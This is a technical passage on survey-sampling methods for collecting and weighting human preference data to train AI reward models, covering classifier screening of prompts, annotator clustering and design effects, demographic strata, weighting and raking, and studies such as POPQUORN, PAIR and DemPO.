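Two-phase sampling reduces the cost of screening by applying a cheap, imperfect test to a large sample and then an accurate, expensive one to the likely cases. For prompts, the cheap test can be a classifier, a program that estimates whether a prompt belongs to the context, and the expensive test can be a human reader. Kalton and Anderson cite a rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming that the second test should cost at least six times as much as the first, and preferably 40 times or more. Having a person read a prompt should easily cost that much more than running a classifier on it.

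Suppose a classifier flags 80% of end-of-life prompts and 1% of all others. To get 2,000 end-of-life prompts, the developer runs it on 500,000 logged prompts, of which 2,500 are end-of-life prompts. It flags 2,000 of those 2,500 and 4,975 of the others, so people have to read 6,975 prompts instead of the 400,000 they would have to read without the classifier.

The classifier also misses 500 end-of-life prompts. They make up only 0.1% of the prompts it did not flag, but a fifth of all end-of-life prompts. If the developer draws only from flagged prompts, the missed ones cannot enter the sample. They are also likely to differ from the end-of-life prompts that were flagged. A question that mentions a hospice is easy to recognise, while recognising "What should I say to Dad this weekend?" may depend on something the user wrote earlier. OpenAI notes that signals of self-harm risk can be subtle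 or spread across several messages.

Suppose annotators choose the franker response on 72% of the prompts that the classifier finds and 52% of those it misses. The true share for the context is 68%, but the developer's estimate will centre on 72%. This 4-point error is about three times the standard error of 0.012 in the table above, and collecting more flagged prompts will not reduce it.

The developer could remove the bias by also sampling unflagged prompts, but this would take many more comparisons and make the estimate less precise. A random 5,000 of them would contain about five on end-of-life care, and each of those five would represent 99 prompts. With one comparison per prompt, these large weights would cut the context's effective sample size from 2,000 to about 120. The five prompts would still show that the classifier misses some prompts on the topic.

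A less strict first test is usually better. Kalton and Anderson describe a study of deafness in children that used a lower threshold of hearing loss for the tests at home than for the later laboratory tests. A looser classifier that flagged 95% of end-of-life prompts and 5% of the others would miss only one relevant prompt in 20, but people would have to read about 23,000 prompts to find 2,000 relevant ones. The developer could also sort prompts into several strata by the classifier's score and sample the doubtful ones at a moderate rate, which would avoid the extreme weights.

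### Prompts written to order

Developers can avoid screening by asking doctors, annotators or a language model to write 2,000 end-of-life prompts. These may be good training material, and the developer doesn't have to use private conversations. But no one knows how many real prompts each one represents, so the developer cannot weight them to estimate an average for the context. If the writers mostly wrote questions about stopping treatment, while users mostly asked how to comfort a relative, the developer could not detect the mismatch from the written prompts.

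A probability sample requires every unit to have a known chance of selection. When researchers fill each stratum without known chances, the result is a quota sample, as the online notes *Stratified Sampling* explain. HUMAINE, a study of model preferences covered in a later section, has the same problem because it uses quotas for its demographic groups. Choosing prompts for their difficulty can also make a sample unrepresentative. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes mental health tests built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A developer can instead sample more of the prompts that a model is likely to get wrong, provided it records each prompt's chance of selection.

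Without known probabilities, researchers can still compare groups on a fixed set of prompts. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, used keywords to select prompts about gender from existing test sets. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses. They estimated that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. They also trained separate models for women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. Equal samples suit this purpose, but the results do not show how often such differences would arise in ordinary use.

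### Responses that differ on the disputed point

A developer can't learn how much group B values frankness from pairs of equally frank responses, even with 500 comparisons, and learns only a little from pairs that differ slightly in frankness. Suppose the reward gap between two responses is b × d plus the effect of other qualities, where d is how much they differ in frankness and b is how much the annotator values frankness. When d is zero, the gap doesn't depend on b. When d is small but not zero, halving it means the developer needs about four times as many comparisons to estimate b equally well.

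If the two responses differed in frankness in only 15% of pairs, only 75 of group B's 500 comparisons would show whether the group prefers franker responses. The standard error for that preference would be 0.058 instead of 0.022. The developer would gain more from changing the responses than from doubling the number of annotators.

Zhang and colleagues applied this reasoning in building Community Alignment, the dataset of 233,319 comparisons mentioned earlier. They again asked one model for a varied set of responses, a method they call negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. In each conversation, annotators chose their favourite of four responses. In the first turn, three came from this method and the fourth was the model's ordinary answer. In later turns, the model wrote all four together. Each choice counts as one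 comparison in the dataset, though a developer can split it into three by pairing the favourite with each of the other responses.

Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India judged answers to prewritten prompts and then to their own prompts, over two to four turns. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written explanation of the choice. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same responses. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so two people's choices may differ just because they saw answers to different prompts.

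The variety still depends on what one model, Llama-3.3-70B, treats as a diverse set of values, and the responses may leave out a view that matters to group B. Choosing responses for their variety also changes the mix of alternatives, which can alter the ranking that pooled training produces. A developer who cares about frankness could ask directly for a frank and a less frank version of the same answer, with the same facts in both.

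Recruitment was harder than generating varied responses. Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators to match the users of generative AI in each country by age, gender, ethnicity and education. They paid annotators $28–90 an hour through a labelling company, but the first round of recruitment, in April and May 2025, missed its targets. A second round, in September and October, focused on the groups underrepresented in the first. The final sample from India was still 69% male. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the annotation software. Requiring some English also made it harder to recruit people with less education.

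Zhang and colleagues then selected 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators to form subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education as well, and they warn against treating these subsets as fully representative. Balancing also does little for very small groups. Indigenous people make up 0.3% of the 703 Brazilian annotators, or about two people, and 0.3% of the balanced Brazilian subset. Researchers would have to oversample them to learn what they prefer.

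The choice of prompts also limits the data on rare contexts. Zhang and colleagues had a model write the shared prompts and told it to avoid physical health, mental or emotional health, and politics. Annotators could still ask about these subjects in their own prompts, but the dataset's main advantage is that many people judge the same responses, and this does not extend to a context like end-of-life care.

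## Many answers from few people: clustering and the limits of demographic groups

The standard error of 0.022 for group B on end-of-life care was calculated on the assumption that 500 different people each made one comparison. A developer is more likely to recruit 25 members of the group and ask each for 20 comparisons. That also gives 500 comparisons, but someone who likes frank answers will tend to keep choosing them, so the twentieth comparison from one person adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians call this clustering, and each annotator is a cluster.

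### The design effect of repeated answers

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike one person's answers are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between people:

ρ = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

When ρ is 0, a person's earlier answers don't help predict the next one, and when it is 1, each person always answers the same way. Suppose group B chooses the franker response 25% of the time and ρ is 0.2. A member who chose the franker response in one pair will choose it in another pair 40% of the time, while a member who rejected it will choose it 20% of the time.

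If a single answer has variance σ², two answers from the same person have a covariance of ρσ². The average of m answers from one person then has a variance of (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), compared with σ²/m for m different people. The design effect is the ratio of the two:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to text classifiers tested on several texts by each writer. With 20 answers per person and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 500 comparisons have an effective sample size of 500 / 4.8, or about 104.

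| Plan | Comparisons | Effective size if ρ = 0.1 | Effective size if ρ = 0.2 | Standard error if ρ = 0.2, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people, 20 each | 500 | 172 | 104 | 0.049 |
| 25 people, 40 each | 1,000 | 204 | 114 | 0.047 |
| 100 people, 5 each | 500 | 357 | 278 | 0.030 |
| 500 people, 1 each | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.022 |

Doubling the number of comparisons made by the same 25 people adds only ten to the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.2, the effective size can't exceed 25 / 0.2 = 125, however many comparisons they make. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the formula for a single cluster, which must supply n(1 − ρ) / (1 − nρ) answers to be as informative as n independent ones. At the same ρ, one person must give 16 answers to match four independent ones, and can't match five with any number of answers.

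The average number of answers per person is a reasonable substitute for m if people supply similar numbers, but it is badly misleading if a few people supply most of the answers. If five of the 25 annotators made 80 comparisons each and the other 20 made five each, the average would still be 20, but the effective size would fall to about 36. In Anthropic's early work, 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback, which would have reduced the effective size of its data in a similar way.

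### Recruiting people or paying for more answers

Spreading the work over more people always increases the effective size, but finding members of a small group costs money. If recruiting a person costs R and each comparison costs c, the best number of comparisons per person for a given budget is

m = √( (R / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

Suppose screening one person costs as much as buying one comparison. Group B makes up 4% of the population, so recruiting a member takes 25 screenings on average, and the best number of comparisons per person, m, is √(25 × 4) = 10. The plan with 25 people and 20 comparisons each costs as much as 1,125 comparisons. The same budget would pay for about 32 people with ten comparisons each, which raises the effective size from 104 to 115. The plan with 100 people costs 2.7 times as much as the 25-person plan and gives 2.7 times the effective size, so it is no more efficient.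 On the platform where group B makes up 1% of workers, recruiting a member takes 100 screenings on average, and the best m is 20.

### How large the correlation is in practice

The correlation depends on what the developer wants to estimate, so a dataset has no single effective size. In an experiment on documents in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a threshold at the median and 621 for one at the 95th percentile. Likewise, annotators may consistently prefer frank responses but have no consistent preference about length. Group B's 500 comparisons would then have an effective size of about 104 for frankness and nearly 500 for length.

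Comparisons also remove one source of correlation that affects ratings. A harsh rater scores everything low, but this harshness cancels when the rater chooses between two responses. A rater's preference for one kind of response does not cancel, so that rater's choices can still be correlated.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates each judged the same 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. The typical variances in the paper's statistical models imply a correlation of about 0.1 between one reader's choices, which is a rough guide to the amount of clustering in comparison data. In one set of 20 pairs, GPT-5's story won 60% of the 140 votes against GPT-4o's. If the votes were independent, the 95% interval would run from 52% to 68%, and GPT-5 would be the clear winner. The interval that allows for differences between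 readers and between pairs runs from 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes 50% and is about as wide as 32 independent votes would give.

A large number of ratings can hide how few people gave them. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated 290 outputs from each of eight systems, for 6,960 ratings in total. The differences between systems look overwhelming when compared with the variation among individual ratings (F = 18.6). But the three raters disagreed about which systems were better. If they are meant to represent a wider population, the differences should be tested against that disagreement, which lowers F to 0.59 and leaves no evidence that the systems differ.

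### POPQUORN and its reanalysis

Clustering can also make groups appear to differ when the evidence is weak. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people, with samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race. In the part on offensiveness, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 ("Not offensive at all") to 5 ("Very offensive"), producing 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments.

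Pei and Jurgens fitted a regression that gave each comment its own baseline and estimated how far each demographic group's ratings differed from it. They concluded that Black participants found the same comments more offensive than other racial groups did, and that people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. Their regression did not give each annotator a baseline, so it treated 50 ratings from one person as if they came from 50 people.

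*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) repeats the regression and then adds an intercept for each annotator, which allows for individual differences in how high people rate. The table gives some of the coefficients, in points on the five-point scale, with standard errors in brackets. The comparison groups are Asian participants for race, men for gender and people over 65 for age.

| Group | Without annotator intercepts | With annotator intercepts |
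|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| White | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.13) |
| Non-binary | −0.23 (0.06) | −0.23 (0.21) |
| Aged 60–64 | 0.20 (0.05) | 0.19 (0.18) |

Adding annotator intercepts hardly changes the coefficients, but it makes the standard errors about 3.6 times as large, and the number of statistically significant demographic coefficients falls from 14 of 16 to none. This increase implies a design effect of about 12.7, which at 50 ratings per person corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 between ratings by the same person. For comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings therefore provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent ratings.

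The reanalysis leaves open whether the groups differ. The estimate for Black participants is still 0.19, with a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.50, so the data are consistent with both a sizeable difference and no difference. If the true difference is 0.19, a study would need about 1,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Unlimited further ratings from the same 262 people would reduce the standard error by only about 3%.

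Maurer and colleagues also fitted larger models that included features of the texts. In POPQUORN, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. A group can therefore differ from others on certain texts, as group B does on end-of-life care, but differ little on average.

### Are demographic groups good strata?

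Strata can make an overall average more precise or provide separate estimates for groups the developer cares about.

Demographic groups are poor strata for the first purpose because most of the variation lies within them. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much attributes such as age, race and country explain differences in how people label the same text. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of this variation in any of three datasets, and the maximum in POPQUORN was 2.6%. Stratifying by an attribute that explains 2.6% of the variation reduces the variance of an average by at most 2.6%. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups.

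In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added group-specific layers to models that predict how individual annotators label toxic content, and found no significant improvement. The ecological fallacy is assuming that a group's average describes its members.

The share of variation explained is a poor measure for the second purpose. In the running example, group B chooses the franker response on end-of-life care 25% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 70% of the time. Yet group membership explains only 3.6% of the variation in that context, because group B is 4% of the population. The split would be visible in agreement rates for that context, since two people from the same group would agree 58% of the time and two from different groups 40%. But averaging agreement rates over all contexts would hide it, because end-of-life care makes up only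 0.5% of prompts.

Wang and colleagues argue that demographics are more useful for predicting groups than individuals. When they gave language models each annotator's profile and prompted them to reason about it, accuracy on individual labels barely changed, but the models better predicted the share of annotators who would find a text offensive. The mean squared error of that prediction fell from 0.263 to 0.235 for demographic groups and from 0.191 to 0.128 for all annotators together. Part of the gain arose because the models predicted less consensus when they had a profile, so not all of it is evidence of differences between groups.

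The best evidence for demographic strata in preference data comes from HUMAINE, in which people held a conversation with two models side by side and chose between them. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Among the 28 models tested, a model's rank within an age group differed from its rank in the whole sample by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked second among British participants aged 18–34 and tenth among those over 55. Some differences are inevitable because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, but the strata were of similar size, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues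 work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Their statistical model has no term for individual participants, though this matters less than in POPQUORN because each person gave only about five judgements.

How much demographics matter also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares five datasets and finds a weak demographic signal in judgements of chatbot safety. The signal is strongest in ratings of doctor-patient conversations, especially for age, which suggests that age is worth recording for end-of-life care. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) reports significant demographic divides in which answers people prefer when a model advises on a dilemma. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) studies labels for posts about US elections and finds that most associations with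 demographics are small. The largest, between ideology and labelling a post as speculation, is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study's significance tests treat about 3,000 assignments as independent, so they may have the same flaw as the original POPQUORN analysis.

### Stated values and past answers

A developer could instead group people by their values or their past answers. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a short description of the values behind some of a person's ratings. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings from that description. On four large datasets, past ratings predicted best, and the descriptions kept more than 70% of the predictive information in those ratings. Demographics added little, except on political opinions, where party affiliation was very informative.

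Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups with similar value profiles. In a dataset on toxic chatbot responses, two such groups captured 60% of the predictive information in people's past ratings and did better than grouping by country. One group was very tolerant of offensive language, while the other was sensitive to possible harm. A split into four groups cut across demographic lines, but on political opinions the groups largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives.

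The advantage is smaller for judgements of whole responses. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests whether a language model can predict a person's judgements from examples of that person's earlier work. With eight examples, the model predicted 52.5% of helpfulness judgements correctly, compared with 48.3% when the examples came from other people. For harmlessness, the figures were 50.1% and 46.0%, and with a single example there was no advantage.

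Values and past answers are also harder to use as strata than demographic groups. A developer can recruit people by age from a platform's existing records, but must ask them about their values or collect some comparisons before it can sort them by either. It also needs to know each stratum's share of the population, which a census provides for age groups but not for people who tolerate bluntness. If the developer sorts people by their past answers, it must then measure the groups on new ones. Otherwise, people who happened to choose several frank responses would form a group that seemed to like frankness. A workable compromise is to recruit by demographic group and include a few questions on values, so that the developer can check later which explains more of the difference in preferences.

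### The cost in privacy

When Pei and Jurgens asked annotators for demographic details, explained why, and let them decline, more than 95% answered. But they asked at the end of the task, and a developer who wants to oversample group B has to know who belongs to it beforehand. To find 25 members by screening, the developer must put a possibly sensitive question to about 625 people, 600 of whom will not be recruited.

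Members of small groups are also easier to identify. If the developer records three age bands, two genders and three levels of education, the 25 members of group B fall into 18 possible combinations, and many will be the only person in theirs. Even with names removed, an employer or relative who knows those details could identify the person, and the comparisons would reveal that person's views on dying.

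Replacing demographics with values does not remove the problem. Sorensen and colleagues warn that people may not want their values exposed, and that a model may infer the wrong values from their ratings. They suggest that people could write or correct their own profiles. They also defend collecting demographics, even when these predict individual answers poorly, because checking whether a system serves groups equally well requires knowing who belongs to each group. A developer can reduce the risk by recording only whether someone belongs to group B, but then it cannot correct for a sample that is younger or more educated than the group as a whole.

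## Weighting the sample back to the population

After the oversampling described earlier, group B made 500 of the developer's 2,000 comparisons on end-of-life care, or a quarter, although it is only 4% of the population. Weighting corrects this after collection by counting some comparisons more than others.

Polling organisations do this routinely. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a 2016 survey in which Hispanic people made up 24% of the sample (543 of 2,245 respondents) but 15% of the population. Pew weighted their answers down to 15% for national figures and used all 543 respondents' answers to describe Hispanic Americans. An ordinary survey three months earlier had reached only 291 Hispanic respondents.

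### Inverse-probability weights and post-stratification

An inverse-probability weight is one divided by a person's chance of entering the sample. Suppose the target population is a million people and each annotator makes one comparison. The developer samples 500 of the 40,000 members of group B, so each had a one in 80 chance of selection and stands for 80 people. It samples 1,500 of the other 960,000 people, so each stands for 640. Only the ratio between the weights affects a weighted average, so the developer can divide them by 500, their mean across all 2,000 annotators, which gives 0.16 for group B and 1.28 for everyone else.

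Now suppose 75% of group B and 40% of everyone else prefer a response that suggests involving the family in the decision. The raw share of choices for that response is

0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 40% = 48.75%

and the weighted share is

0.25 × 0.16 × 75% + 0.75 × 1.28 × 40% = 41.4%

The second figure is the result for a population with 4% in group B. The raw figure differs from it by about 7 percentage points, or six times the standard error.

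Post-stratification produces the same weights by dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the sample, which gives 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16 and 0.96 / 0.75 = 1.28. It suits crowdwork platforms, where people decide whether to take a job and nobody knows their chances of selection. However, the developer has to assume that the annotators in each group express the same preferences as the rest of the group would.

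That assumption is easy to forget with small groups. Tufts University's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* reports that 13.5% of crime victims in the CES, a very large American survey, were Black, while the FBI's figures put the share at 26%. Weights that make a whole sample representative may leave a small group inside it unrepresentative. If the developer found all its group B annotators on one website for students, a weight of 0.16 would correct the group's share of the sample, but the opinions would still be those of students on that website rather than of group B as a whole.

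Each comparison's weight is the annotator's weight times the context's weight. End-of-life care makes up 10% of the 20,000 comparisons but 0.5% of real prompts, so its context weight is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. In the overall average, a comparison in that context has a weight of 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008 if the annotator is in group B and 0.064 otherwise.

### Raking and trimming

Post-stratifying on several characteristics at once requires knowing the population share of every combination and having at least one annotator in each. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ipsos, a polling company, weights its American panel on characteristics that include income (six brackets), Hispanic origin (five categories), home ownership and living in a metropolitan area, and these four alone make 120 combinations.

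Raking needs only the totals for each characteristic. The developer adjusts the weights to match the first set of totals, then the second, and repeats until they match both. Suppose 100 of group B's 500 comparisons and 400 of the other 1,500 come from people over 55, who make up 35% of the population.

1. Weights of 0.16 and 1.28 bring group B to 4%, but people over 55 make up only 26.4% of the weighted sample.
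2. Multiplying the weights of people over 55 by 1.33 and those of younger people by 0.88 brings the older share to 35%. Group B slips to 3.9%.
3. A second, much smaller adjustment for group B returns it to 4% and leaves the older share at 34.99%.

The final weights range from 0.15 for younger members of group B to 1.70 for older people outside it. Raking matched both totals without any information about the ages of people in group B. In the weighted sample, 27% of the group is over 55, but that figure depends on whom the developer recruited. If the true figure is 50%, and older members' views about dying differ from those of younger members, raking will not correct the error.

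A few very large weights can make an estimate unstable, so statisticians often trim them to a set maximum. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a guide to training models on health surveys, notes that trimming makes estimates more stable but adds a small bias.

The bias can be large enough to matter. In the earlier example of screening prompts with a classifier, the five missed prompts each had a weight of 99, against 1 for each of the 2,000 flagged prompts, and annotators chose the franker response less often on the missed prompts. With full weights, the estimate averages the true 68% and has a standard error of 4.5 points. Capping the weights at 40 halves the standard error to 2.2 points but raises the average estimate to 70.2%, a bias of 2.2 points. The typical total error still falls, from 4.5 to 3.1 points. In practice, a developer can't do this calculation,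 because it depends on how much the missed prompts differ from the others, which the developer doesn't know.

### Kish's design effect

Leslie Kish, whose formula for clustering appeared in the previous section, also derived one for unequal weights:

design effect = mean of the squared weights / square of the mean weight

The weights in the example average 1, so the design effect is

0.25 × 0.16² + 0.75 × 1.28² = 1.24

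and the 2,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 1,620. The loss comes from the 500 comparisons by group B, which took a quarter of the budget and now contribute 4% of the average.

For a given difference in sampling rates, the loss is largest when the strata are equal in size. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, tabulate the design effect for two strata. If one stratum is 5% of the population, sampling it at four times the other's rate gives a design effect of 1.11, and sampling it at 20 times the other's rate gives 1.86. With equal strata, the 20-fold difference gives 5.51.

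Kish's formula assumes that answers vary equally in every stratum. This is roughly true for choices between two responses, but it can be badly wrong in other cases. Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, estimated the total spending of American mental health organisations from a sample of 50, in which organisations with more beds had a higher chance of selection. Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.26, while a formula that accounted for the link between beds and spending gave 0.71. By the second formula, sampling with unequal weights made the estimate more precise than a simple random sample of the same size would have.

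The design effects for weighting and clustering multiply when the clustering is similar in every stratum. If every annotator made 20 comparisons and the correlation between one person's choices were 0.2, the combined design effect would be 1.24 × 4.8 = 5.9, and the effective sample size for the context would fall to about 340. Weighting does not reduce the effective sample size for group B's own average, because all its members have the same weight.

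### Precision without influence

A proportionate sample of 2,000 comparisons on end-of-life care would include about 80 from group B. Oversampling raises that to 500 and cuts the standard error of the group's average from 0.056 to 0.022, if each comparison comes from a different person. Weighting then returns the group's share of the training loss to 4%, so the pooled reward gap is 0.76, as it would be with a random sample.

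Oversampling followed by weighting therefore helps group B only if the developer uses the group's own estimate. The developer could test the finished model against it, or train a reward model that gives the group a separate score.

A developer who wants group B to have more influence can give it more weight. If group B and everyone else each had half the weight, the pooled share choosing the franker response would be 47.5%, and the reward gap would be −0.10. The less frank response gets the higher reward when group B has more than 44% of the weight. Census data can't determine how much weight to give the group for this purpose, so the developer should choose it openly rather than default to the group's share of the sample.

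### Weighting annotators and weighting prompts

Annotator weights and context weights both multiply the loss, but they affect a reward model differently because the model takes the prompt as an input but not the annotator.

Take one prompt and one pair of responses. Let u be a group's share of the weight on that prompt, and p the proportion of the group that chooses response A. A reward model flexible enough to fit each prompt separately minimises its loss when

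σ(r(A) − r(B)) = the sum of u × p over the groups

Changing the annotators' weights changes u, and therefore the reward gap that the model should learn. That gap stays the same when the context's weight changes, because this only multiplies the whole loss on that prompt by a constant.

Context weights matter when the model can't fit every prompt. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The line can't match the whole curve, so the weights determine where it fits well and where it doesn't.

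Suppose people choose the shorter response 40% of the time on end-of-life care and 70% of the time elsewhere. A reward model that could learn only a single preference about length would give shorter responses a lead of 0.84 if end-of-life care had 0.5% of the weight, and 0.58 if it had 20%. Both are wrong for end-of-life care, where the lead should be −0.41. A model that could recognise the context would learn −0.41 there and 0.85 elsewhere under either weighting, given enough data. For such a model, collecting more comparisons on a rare context therefore helps more than adding weight to the few already collected.

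Group weights and context weights are harder to separate when prompts reveal something about the annotator. In PRISM, people judged answers to their own prompts. If members of group B phrased their prompts in a recognisable way, a reward model could learn to treat those prompts differently, and raising the group's weight would have partly the same effect as raising the weight of a context.

### Copying comparisons: PAIR

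How to use weights in training was one of the open questions in a 2025 talk by Eckman. One answer is Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies training examples instead of changing the loss. Eckman, Ma and colleagues, in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, describe three steps:

1. Divide each group's share of the population by its share of the annotators.
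2. Multiply all the weights by a constant that brings them close to whole numbers.
3. Include each annotation as many times as its rounded weight.

In the running example, multiplying 0.16 and 1.28 by 6.25 gives 1 and 8. The developer would keep one copy of each comparison by group B and eight copies of each remaining comparison, for 12,500 rows in total. The copies add no information, so the effective sample size is still about 1,620, and a standard error calculated from 12,500 rows would be much too small.

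Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets with two simulated types of annotator, strict and lenient. For each tweet, they started with the proportion of 12 real people who had called it offensive. They raised this proportion to get the strict type's probability of calling the tweet offensive, and lowered it by the same amount for the lenient type. They varied this amount from 5 to 30 percentage points. Half the simulated population was strict and half lenient.

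The representative dataset had six lenient and six strict annotations for every tweet. A skewed dataset had six lenient and three strict, so the weights were 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for lenient annotations and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for strict ones. Multiplying by 4/3 turned these into 1 and 2, so PAIR added one copy of every strict annotation. Another skewed dataset had nine lenient and three strict annotations per tweet, the same total of 12 as the representative one, which let the researchers separate the effect of the mix from the effect of having fewer annotations. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classifying text, five times on each dataset.

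For offensive language, models trained on the skewed data predicted the wrong average rate of offensiveness, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. With PAIR, the error stayed close to that of models trained on the representative data. F1 scores, which measure accuracy on yes-or-no labels, were about the same for all four datasets, so a developer who checked only F1 would not have noticed the error or that PAIR reduced it.

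The improvement is in the average over all tweets, where an overestimate on one tweet can cancel an underestimate on another. An earlier version of the paper labelled this measure as an error per tweet. The corrected version adds the true error per tweet in an appendix, where the trend resembles the trend in F1 more than the trend in the average. The evidence therefore supports using PAIR to correct overall rates, as weighting does in a survey.

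For hate speech, a rarer label at 16.7% of the annotations, PAIR did not clearly improve either measure. Eckman and colleagues suspect there were too few positive labels for the annotator mix to matter much. When they repeated the analysis on tweets on which the original annotators had split fairly evenly, the models trained on representative and adjusted data did better than the others on hate speech too.

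The simulated conditions favour weighting because all differences between annotators come from their type, and the researchers know each person's type and the population shares exactly. Real annotators' recorded characteristics often predict their labels much less well. The researchers also simulated each dataset only once.

### Drawing a panel by lot: DemPO

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) test weighting on real preference data in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), borrows from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers choose members by lottery while making sure the group resembles the population.

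The pool was the 1,394 people in PRISM with usable comparisons, and the target population was adults in the United States. Sana and colleagues set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. A panel had to come within 10% of the target for each category, so a category with 20% of the population needed between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could satisfy all the quotas had 145 members.

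Many panels of 145 would qualify. An algorithm called LEXIMIN assigns each of them a probability, so as to make the lowest chance that any individual has of being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The researchers used this lottery in two ways:

- For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons.
- For the Soft Panel, they trained on everybody's comparisons and weighted each person by that person's chance of selection.

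The Soft Panel weights are the selection probabilities themselves, while survey weights are usually their inverse. Inverse weights correct for distortion that the selection lottery introduced into the sample. With the Soft Panel, the pool was distorted before the lottery, and the selection probabilities describe how to correct it.

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model without previous chat training, on each version of the data. They also trained it on the full pool without weights, and on data from the 230 people in PRISM's own representative American sample, labelled US-Rep. They compared the resulting models using 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 American adults had written and voted on in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

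| Training data | People | Pairs of responses | Approximate passes through the data | Average number of rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the full-pool model, the Hard Panel model won 61.8% of the time and the Soft Panel model 52.0%. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback makes a model better reflect the values of a representative public.

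Their own mathematics makes this hard to accept as an explanation for the Hard Panel's lead. Let Lᵢ be the average loss on person i's comparisons and πᵢ the chance that the lottery selects that person. The Hard Panel's loss is the sum of Lᵢ over the panel's members, divided by 145. Averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw, each person contributes in proportion to πᵢ, which gives

(π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + π₁₃₉₄L₁₃₉₄) / 145

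This equals the Soft Panel's loss. On average, both schemes train towards the same target and are equally representative, so the gap between 61.8% and 52.0% must have another cause.

One possible explanation is chance, since Sana and colleagues drew only one panel of 145 people, and a different panel might have produced a better or worse model. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's rankings, so they don't account for variation between panels.

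Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model received 3,538 training updates, or about 20 passes through the Hard Panel's data but only two through the full pool. Among the trained models, those that made more passes ranked higher. Because the models trained on smaller datasets had changed more, Sana and colleagues retrained them with fewer updates to match the amount of change. The order stayed the same and the gaps narrowed slightly, but the Hard Panel model still made about 12 passes, so the retraining didn't rule out repetition.

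The panel's composition also counts against the stated explanation. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, yet its model beat the one trained on American participants 57.6% of the time when judged by principles that Americans had written. The quotas also apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel can have the right number of older people and of Hispanic people but no one who is both. A group that makes up 4% of the population would get six of the 145 members.

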